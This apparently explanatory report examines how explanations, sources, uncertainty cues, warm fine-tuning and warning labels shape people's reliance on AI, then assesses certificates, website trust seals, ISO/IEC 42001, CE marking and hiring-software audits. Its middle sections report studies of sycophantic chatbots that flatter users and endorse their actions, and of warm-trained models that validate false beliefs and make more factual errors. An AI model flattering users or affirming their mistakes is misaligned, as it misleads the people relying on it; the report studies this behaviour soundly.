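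| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |

In both experiments, a one-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and a few more wrong ones. This partly confirms the earlier finding that explanations persuade people whether or not the AI is right. But acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so the gap between them grew, whereas it shrank in the worked example.

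With reasoning traces, people accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. The experiment is too small to rank the kinds of explanation, or to establish that any of them made people better at judging answers.

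One study provides a good example of people feeling that they understand a system when they don't. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the arguments after the first model had answered, so the arguments could not have described how the first model reached its answer.

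Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were correct 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. This doesn't show that unhelpful traces are better, because people may have disliked the traces that led to wrong answers. But an explanation that people find helpful doesn't necessarily help them judge the answer.

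### What helps people catch mistakes

Sources worked better than explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and increased acceptance of right ones by about 6. But in Ding and colleagues' study, links raised trust even when software had picked them at random. The results may differ partly because Kim's team checked that its sources were real and relevant to the question. Kim's participants also used the sources more. Of the 308 participants, 119 opened at least one link, and 45 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

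Adding an explanation to the sources seems to have undone much of this benefit, because people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, compared with 68.2% with sources alone. They also opened slightly fewer links, though that difference could be due to chance. A persuasive explanation may make people think they don't need to check the answer.

People also caught more mistakes when an explanation contradicted itself. In one answer, Theta wrongly claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those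 with consistent explanations. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier.

Explanations brought a large improvement in one of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, in which people answered logic questions from the American law-school entrance test with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Each group had 20 people.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
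|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI would have done alone, and even they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. On the team's visual puzzles, by contrast, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation.

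Whether an explanation helped probably depended on whether people could check it. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question, but it is harder to compare a paragraph of prose, or a coloured map of important areas, with a pattern of shapes. The successful cases also gave people information that differed between right and wrong answers, such as a source that disagreed or a step that didn't follow. The presence of an explanation doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones if every answer comes with one, and neither does its length if the model writes just as much when it is wrong.

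#### Statements of uncertainty

A statement of uncertainty can be informative in the same way, provided the system is more often wrong when it sounds unsure. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the trials where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

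But participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer is useful only if people can do something about it, such as look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision, and the experiment offered none of these options.

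Signs of uncertainty can also discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on where to show a model's uncertainty, found that marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more overall. Marks on the relations between pieces of information made them click fewer links and search the web less. Users may have treated the marks as if someone had already done the checking. Earlier results on individual words, summarized in *PaperTrail* (2026), were different. Such marks reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and they did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

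Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results across their 22 experiments. Explanations based on examples or on the features that influenced an output had no clear effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. Getting a second opinion helped, as did designs that made people think about the problem before accepting advice. But 20 of the experiments used people without relevant expertise, and about a third used a simulated AI, so a doctor working with a familiar system may behave differently.

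### Training models to sound warmer

A developer can also make a system more reassuring by changing its manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects the content of its answers. They defined warmth as how far a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. They had GPT-4o make the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing the facts. They then gave five models further training, known as fine-tuning, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

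The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The increase was larger than average when users said they were sad (11.9 points) or stated a false belief along with the question (11 points). In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models will tell a user that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model might call it "an interesting response".

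Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals at mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. Only the smallest model lost much general knowledge.

#### Is warmth to blame?

Further training in any style can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models performed about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the extra mistakes, though the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways.

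A later experiment points the other way. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used 15,870 conversations from the same collection to train two versions of each of three small models, one on warm rewrites of the replies and one on the original replies. Accuracy on the trivia, common-falsehood and medical tests fell by an average of 5.9 points with the warm replies and 6.3 points with the original ones. The researchers attribute both declines to the mismatch between the long conversations used in training and the short factual questions used in the tests.

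The two results may be compatible. Shi's models had about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the cold models in the first study had at least 32 billion. Small models may lose knowledge more easily in any further training, as the smallest model in the first study did. Neither team trained a large model on the original replies, which would be the most useful comparison.

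Shi and colleagues also tried training material that was closer to the tests. With 4,803 of these examples, all written warmly, accuracy on the three factual tests changed by no more than 3 points for any model. Training a model to be warm therefore doesn't have to reduce its factual accuracy. But all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether they stay honest under pressure. When the researchers matched the tone to the subject, with firm replies to users' mistaken claims and warm ones only for emotional support, two models' honesty scores fell by 6 and 8 points and the third's rose by 20. The honesty test had only 125 questions, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

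Telling a model to be agreeable has uneven effects too. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares 13 open models playing agreeable and disagreeable characters. Playing an agreeable character made some models much more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, but made little difference to others.

None of these studies measured whether warmth makes users feel safer. It seems likely that it does, since people who like a technology tend to judge its risks as lower. If so, a developer that makes a system warmer without checking its accuracy could increase both users' confidence and their risk. A warm manner also has benefits, particularly for people in distress, so developers should aim for a system that can comfort someone and still correct them.

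### Warning people about a sycophantic chatbot

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In a study summarised in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Experiments have found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot makes people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, although people tend to prefer such chatbots.

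One proposed remedy is a warning label, which is supposed to lower confidence where a certification label raises it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three such labels with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real dispute from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. A quarter of participants saw no label. The others saw one of these above the chat throughout the conversation:

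- a statement that the chatbot is AI, not human
- a warning that it may agree with users even when they are wrong
- the same warning, with a statement that this can harm relationships and well-being

The first label had no detectable effect on any measure, although lawmakers have focused on labels of this kind. The table shows the effects of the other two labels compared with no label, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

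| Measure | Warning about agreement | Warning that also mentions harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the changes in the first three rows were statistically significant. People trusted the chatbot a little less after a warning, but they were about as convinced that they had been right and no more inclined to apologise or make amends.

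The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The effects on trust were small, and only slightly larger than the effect on people's belief that they were in the right. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The warnings could have reduced that belief by as much as 0.19 or 0.20, so a small but useful effect remains possible. The evidence against a useful effect is firmer for people's intention to repair the conflict, at least with the stronger label, where the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.09.

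#### Why trust and influence can separate

People judge the chatbot when asked whether they trust it, but judge themselves when asked about the dispute. They can accept that a chatbot is biased and still find its arguments convincing, because they have just spent eight turns hearing reasons why they behaved well. The warnings also didn't change how understood and validated people felt, and sycophancy may work through this feeling. People may also have believed the warning but thought it applied to more gullible users.

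The experiment relied on what people reported about their judgement and intentions, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In Kim's experiment on sources, which recorded actual choices, the pattern was reversed, and people thought better of a response but relied on it less. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but reduced the share of those wrong answers they accepted from 78.2% to 68.2%.

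A survey of trust can therefore mislead. It would make the sources look like a cause of over-reliance when they reduced it, and the warning labels look more protective than they were. A regulator who required a label and then saw trust fall might conclude that users were safer, even though the chatbot would still give the same advice and people might still follow it.

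## Certificates and labels

Developers put warning labels on chatbots to make users more careful. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that such labels can lower trust in a sycophantic chatbot with little effect on its influence. Certificates, by contrast, let people rely on a check someone else has made, which is useful because most people cannot test an AI system themselves. How much confidence a certificate justifies depends on how easily an unsafe system can get one and on what the assessor examined.

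### When a certificate is informative

Suppose customers prefer certified systems and any supplier can apply for a certificate. Suppliers will apply if they expect to gain more from the certificate than it costs them to get it. The certificate therefore separates safe suppliers from unsafe ones only if:

cost to a safe supplier < gain from the certificate < cost to an unsafe supplier

Economists call a certificate that meets this condition an informative signal. Suppose the certificate brings in €100,000 of extra business. The supplier of a safe system can pass by spending €40,000 on fees and paperwork. The supplier of an unsafe system would have to spend €150,000 to hide its faults from competent testers, so it doesn't apply. But if the assessor only reads documents that the supplier wrote, the unsafe supplier might hide the faults and pass for €45,000, so both would apply. A higher fee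 wouldn't solve this, because safe and unsafe suppliers pay the same fee, so the assessment has to be harder for an unsafe system to pass.

If a certificate becomes well known and its worth to a supplier rises to €200,000, spending €150,000 on cheating becomes profitable. A certificate that the public trusts therefore needs stricter checks than an obscure one. If its worth falls below €40,000, even safe suppliers stop applying.

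In real certification schemes, some unsafe systems pass and some safe ones fail or never apply. A customer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a certificate should change their mind. The table is for a customer who initially thinks a system has a 50% chance of being safe.

| Share of safe systems certified | Share of unsafe systems certified | Chance that a certified system is safe | Chance that an uncertified system is safe |
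|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Suppose there are 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones. If a certifier approves 90 of the safe systems and 10 of the unsafe ones, 90% of certified systems are safe. If a lax certifier approves the same 90 safe systems but 60 unsafe ones, only 90 of the 150 certified systems are safe, or 60%. A certificate then raises the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 60%, while a missing certificate lowers it to 20%, so a customer learns more from a missing certificate.

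When unsafe suppliers are more likely than safe ones to hold a certificate, customers should prefer a system without it. This could happen if safe suppliers rely on their reputation and don't apply, while unsafe ones need something to reassure customers. Economists call this adverse selection. The certificate looks the same to customers whether safe suppliers are more, less or equally likely to hold it, and customers rarely know what share of safe or unsafe systems gets one.

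### Website trust seals

Researchers can sometimes estimate those shares for an older kind of certificate. From the late 1990s, many websites paid to display a seal that was supposed to show they handled personal data properly. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked how sites with two of the best-known American seals behaved. One seal came from TRUSTe and the other from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, a network that handles complaints about companies.

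To measure the sites' behaviour, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with the two certifiers' lists of members.

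| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal. Almost 95% of the sites with the seal were still trustworthy, so a well-informed visitor would have treated it as only a mildly bad sign. The difference between the two groups remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also remained among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

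The tests did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still keep the seal if its privacy policy allowed it. Edelman argued that general conduct was the right thing to test because visitors took the seal as a sign of it. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to the study that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It added that one of the four offenders Edelman had named was on its list by mistake and had never had a seal. Such errors matter when the certified group has only 50 untrustworthy sites. But about 27 of the 50 would have to be errors to bring the rate among certified sites down to the 2.5% found elsewhere, and an overly strict test would presumably have failed uncertified sites too.

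#### Why one seal did better

Both certifiers charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine. TRUSTe relied mainly on the sites' own assessments, while BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. BBBOnLine's certification would therefore have been harder for an untrustworthy site to get, as the signalling condition requires.

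Edelman concluded that BBBOnLine's seal had some positive value, but the evidence is weak because three bad sites out of 287 are too few to rule out chance. His estimate for the seal was negative among sites with forms or downloads, though that could also be due to chance. Careful checking kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

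TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. In January 1998 it had 28 members, none of which SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. (This share is lower than 5.4% because it covers the whole list, not just popular sites.) Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites then benefited from it while the public was slow to notice. He had no ratings from the 1990s, so the trend depends on the assumption that sites behaved the same way throughout.

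TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict, because it earned fees only from the sites it certified. According to Edelman, it revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require any member to change anything in response. TRUSTe disputed this account of its enforcement and cited its public expulsion of Gratis Internet.

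#### Seals without the yearly check

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, later accused TRUSTe of skipping the annual reviews it had promised for every certified company. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do these reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The case ended with a final order in March 2015.

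The review was a visitor's only reason to believe a seal, but visitors couldn't tell which seals had a recent review behind them. The missed reviews don't show that those sites were mistreating anyone's data, only that TRUSTe hadn't done the checks it promised.

### Do certificates make people trust AI?

Three recent studies of AI certificates and labels seem to disagree. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) found a clear increase in trust. The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, chosen to match the population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated both, learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate, and then rated both again as if the systems had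 received the label.

| Average rating (0 to 100) | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 |

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

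Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested a stronger kind of assurance. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that testers try. For example, a proof might show that an automated financial adviser, or robo-adviser, never recommends a risky portfolio to a customer who wants to avoid risk, but it would not show that the recommended portfolio will make money.

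The researchers asked 520 people in an online German sample to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. A quarter got a human adviser. The rest got a robo-adviser with no assurance, one certified by TÜV (a German organisation known for inspecting cars), or one that had been formally verified.

| Robo-adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
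|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. Tausch and colleagues still suspect that verification influenced behaviour, perhaps without people noticing, because the median investment was €15,000 higher than with no assurance. But the differences in investment were not statistically significant (p = 0.54). The means differ by only about €4,300, and given the spread of the answers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000. The median is also unreliable because people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can change it a lot. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether verification changes how much people invest.

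#### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers designed the studies. In the Swiss survey, the same people gave ratings before and after hearing about the label, answering questions in between about how important its criteria were. They could easily guess that the researchers expected a higher rating the second time. Nobody gave two ratings without hearing about the label in between, so the survey cannot show how much of the increase came from the label. Participants in the robo-adviser study saw only one adviser each, so they had nothing to compare it with.

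The wording also differed. People with the certified robo-adviser read that the certificate covered standards and processes but did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. This caveat was accurate, but advertisements rarely include one like it, and it may have cancelled out the reassurance. People with the verified adviser read that it had formal guarantees of correct functioning, but few probably knew what a formal proof is. In Wischnewski's study, participants understood verification seals the least, although they wanted verification the most.

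Another explanation is that a certificate helps only if trust is already low. The Swiss results fit this, since the label had a larger effect when the stakes were high and initial trust was lower. The robo-adviser results don't fit it well, because trust in the adviser without assurance was near the middle of the scale, which left plenty of room for an increase.

The certificate's issuer also seems to matter. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels that summarised a model's accuracy and resource use. The labels were based on the European energy labels for household appliances. One interviewee called them "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended mostly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, and they disagreed about whether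 developers should be allowed to certify themselves. Interviews with 16 people cannot show how much a label changes trust, but they support Wischnewski's finding about issuers.

Certificates may also matter less once people have used a system. *Certified But Imperfect*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of an academic experiment, describes how 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and reported less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and people were more disappointed by a system that performed badly if it was certified. But the certificate also helped people follow correct advice, particularly from an unreliable system.

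The robo-adviser's results also mattered far more to people than its assurance. Participants who learned that their investment had gained 10% a year trusted the adviser much more than those who learned it had lost 3% a year, even though the researchers had told them that the market was partly responsible. Experience is good evidence only if users can see when a system fails and why. If failures are rare or hidden, as a biased hiring decision can be, users may never learn from experience that a certificate is misleading.

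#### Reading too much into a label

The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria, grouped under security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running, but people interviewed before the survey noticed that the label did not cover how often an AI gives the right answer, and some thought it could lead to "blind trust" as a result. Only 2 of the 12 interviewees found that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. Yet in the survey, the label raised trust in high-stakes systems, including ones that diagnose illness. Some of that trust may have been in the accuracy of the diagnoses, which the label doesn't cover.

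People can also read too much into a missing label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,354 people that tested labels marking images as AI-generated. The labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. They made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with labelled AI images, but also more hesitant about true ones.

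An AI label shows where an image came from, not whether the claim beside it is true. Participants seem to have treated the label as a warning that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. People could make a similar mistake with safety certificates. If regulators require a certificate only for certain uses of AI, people might conclude that a system without one has failed a check or is too harmless to need certifying, when nobody has examined it.

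### What ISO/IEC 42001 and CE marking cover

Companies often advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. Certification bodies, usually private companies, check the organisation against these requirements. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) emphasises that the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems and that a certificate does not establish that an organisation complies with the European Union's AI Act.

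A company could have a sound procedure for assessing risks, follow it, and still release a chatbot that sometimes gets drug doses wrong. The certificate may be indirect evidence about the chatbot, if well-managed companies tend to build safer systems. But it doesn't contain an error rate or a test result. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* describes an international working group's proposal for joint certificates that would cover both the management system and the product.

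CE marking, by contrast, applies to the product. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk AI system must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and add the CE marking. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An ordinary chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so it has no CE marking under the Act.

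The marking is the supplier's own declaration, and the Act requires an outside check only in some cases:

- For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, suppliers assess their own systems.
- For biometric systems, including emotion recognition, suppliers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task.
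- For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the usual procedure for that product applies, and it often involves a notified body.

If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters CE. Few customers are likely to know this, so the letters may reassure them as much when only the supplier checked the system as when an independent body did.

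Autischer and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the European standards bodies were still working on the standards suppliers are supposed to follow, which were late. If a supplier follows an official standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without the standards, suppliers also had less guidance on what counts as accurate or robust enough.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Its ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, has applied since 2 February 2025. As adopted, the Act set a deadline of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that deadline to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

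### Certification that forces repairs

A certificate can reduce risk even if customers learn very little from it. An unsafe supplier that wants one can either cheat or make its system safe. It will choose to make the system safe if the repairs and the assessment together cost less than the certificate is worth, and less than cheating would cost. If checks are strict and the certificate is valuable, some unsafe suppliers will therefore make their systems safe.

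In its reply to Edelman, TRUSTe wrote that 12% of applicants never earned its seal, and that every site that earned it had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, certification improved those sites, even though a larger share of them were untrustworthy than of other sites.

The two claims are compatible. Suppose 1,000 sites apply for a seal and 100 of them are untrustworthy. The certifier persuades 46 of the 100 to reform, then certifies all 1,000. Now 5.4% of the certified sites are untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites that never applied. A visitor should still be slightly warier of a site with the seal, even though the scheme has reformed almost half of the untrustworthy applicants. Edelman compared certified sites with other sites, not with their own earlier behaviour, so his figures can't rule this out.

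They don't confirm it either, because TRUSTe was defending its own business and didn't report how large the changes were. Rewording a privacy policy would count as a change even if the site kept sending as much junk mail as before. Reassurance could also undo some of the benefit. TRUSTe advertised that its seal had brought one client more registrations. In the example, if the seal increased visits to its members by about 85%, and the extra visitors would otherwise have done nothing risky, as many people would be harmed as before.

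#### Repairing an emotion-recognition system

Autischer and colleagues describe repairs in more detail, but for only one AI system, the software for an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. The software sorts faces into angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The team assessed its reliability and fairness, two of the six areas in a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

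The software's documents reported its accuracy, which was about 54% in the team's reconstruction. The reconstruction gave its chosen answer an average probability of only about 27%, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four possible answers. The documents also didn't give the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in the training images, so nobody could have checked whether the software worked equally well for everyone. The team built a larger model, added images and labelled them by group.

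| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy by age, sex and ethnicity | Unknown | Measured |

The assessment found problems that the documents had not revealed, and it clearly led to repairs. The size of the improvement is less certain because the team used different images for the two tests. The same people built the system, assessed it and decided it had passed.

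They also counted higher confidence as an improvement in reliability, which may be misleading, because a model's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. The old model was right about twice as often as its confidence implied. The new model is more accurate, at 68%, but its confidence is about 79%. If those figures are averages over the same images, it now overstates its accuracy, and people who see its confidence scores will tend to trust it slightly too much.

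The new model also passed on fairness, although its accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The team accepted this because they could not find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They noted that other uses would require a fix. That is reasonable for an art installation, where a mistake only changes the film. But a care home that bought the software because it had "passed on fairness" would be using it on the people for whom it is least accurate.

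## Audits, evaluations and safety cases

A certificate summarizes a check, so it is only as reliable as that check. At a public symposium in February 2004, Atsuyuki Suzuki, a member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, distinguished two things a check can establish. *Substantive safety* is whether a plant is actually safe. *Procedural safety* is whether people follow the prescribed steps for keeping it safe, and whether outsiders can see that they do.

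Suzuki thought both kinds of safety mattered, but he stressed the procedural kind. He argued that nuclear safety now depended less on strong buildings than on the people and institutions that design, run and regulate them, and he wanted operators to check and correct themselves every day. The emphasis made sense so soon after the scandal over TEPCO's falsified inspection records. Many outsiders who cannot judge a reactor can ask whether an inspection took place. But a plant whose staff follow every step is still dangerous if the steps leave something out, such as a tsunami higher than the designers assumed.

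The same distinction applies to AI assurance, which means testing, auditing, certifying and documenting an AI system to justify confidence in it. Some of this work examines the system, and some, like certification to ISO/IEC 42001, examines the organisation's procedures. One can judge how much a check shows about substantive safety by asking whether its result would have been different if the system had been unsafe.

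### The British argument for assurance

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the best-known official case for AI assurance. Its argument has three steps:

1. Assurance produces evidence of how trustworthy an AI system is.
2. This evidence gives people good reason to trust the system, so their confidence rises.
3. Confident people and firms adopt AI faster, and the economy grows.

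The first step fails if the check is too narrow or too small. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose in one reply out of 1,000. An auditor who tries 200 questions has an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous reply. With 3,000 questions, that chance falls to 5%. An auditor who tests only whether the chatbot is polite will miss the problem however many questions they ask.

The roadmap acknowledges that the quality of assurance services in Britain is unclear, that technical standards are still developing, and that auditors struggle to get information from the firms they assess. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

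The second step fails if the auditor would have reported a good result anyway. Assurance firms usually work for the company whose system they assess, and that company can hire a different firm after a harsh report. The government's main remedy is to turn AI assurance into a profession, with a code of ethics, a list of required skills and eventually certificates for individual auditors. These measures would help more with incompetence than with the conflict of interest, since a well-trained auditor may still have a financial reason not to report a fault.

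Good evidence that the method of payment matters comes from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment, but it does show that better-designed audits can reduce harm as well as describe it.

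The third step is about adoption, which increases people's exposure. Even when the confidence is justified, total harm can rise if use grows faster than the risk of each use falls. The step also creates a bad incentive if the purpose of assurance is to speed up adoption, because an audit that finds a serious fault and puts customers off then looks like a setback, even though it may be very useful.

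The UK government tracks the AI assurance industry partly by its size. It counted over 524 companies, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and thinks their value could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. It also plans to stimulate both demand and supply. But the amount of assurance shows little about how safe the systems are, much as Japan's 14 million tests on cattle showed little about what kept beef safe.

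Some customers for assurance have more reason to care about its quality. An insurer that accepts a worthless audit, for example, may have to pay for the accident. According to the trade body techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, investors now ask for assurance evidence before they put money into a company, and insurers consider it when deciding what to cover.

### New York's audits of hiring software

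New York City has required audits of some commercial AI since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software recommends 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. American federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software, unless another law forbids it.

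The audits also measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes two failures that such an audit could easily miss. In one, the American employment regulator accused a tutoring company of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. In the other, a reporter answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. Even useless software that scored everyone at random would have impact ratios close to a perfect 1.

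In the compliance study, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The more than 95% of employers without an audit report didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and the city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters have enough say that the law doesn't cover its software. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means there is no software, exempt software or a violation.

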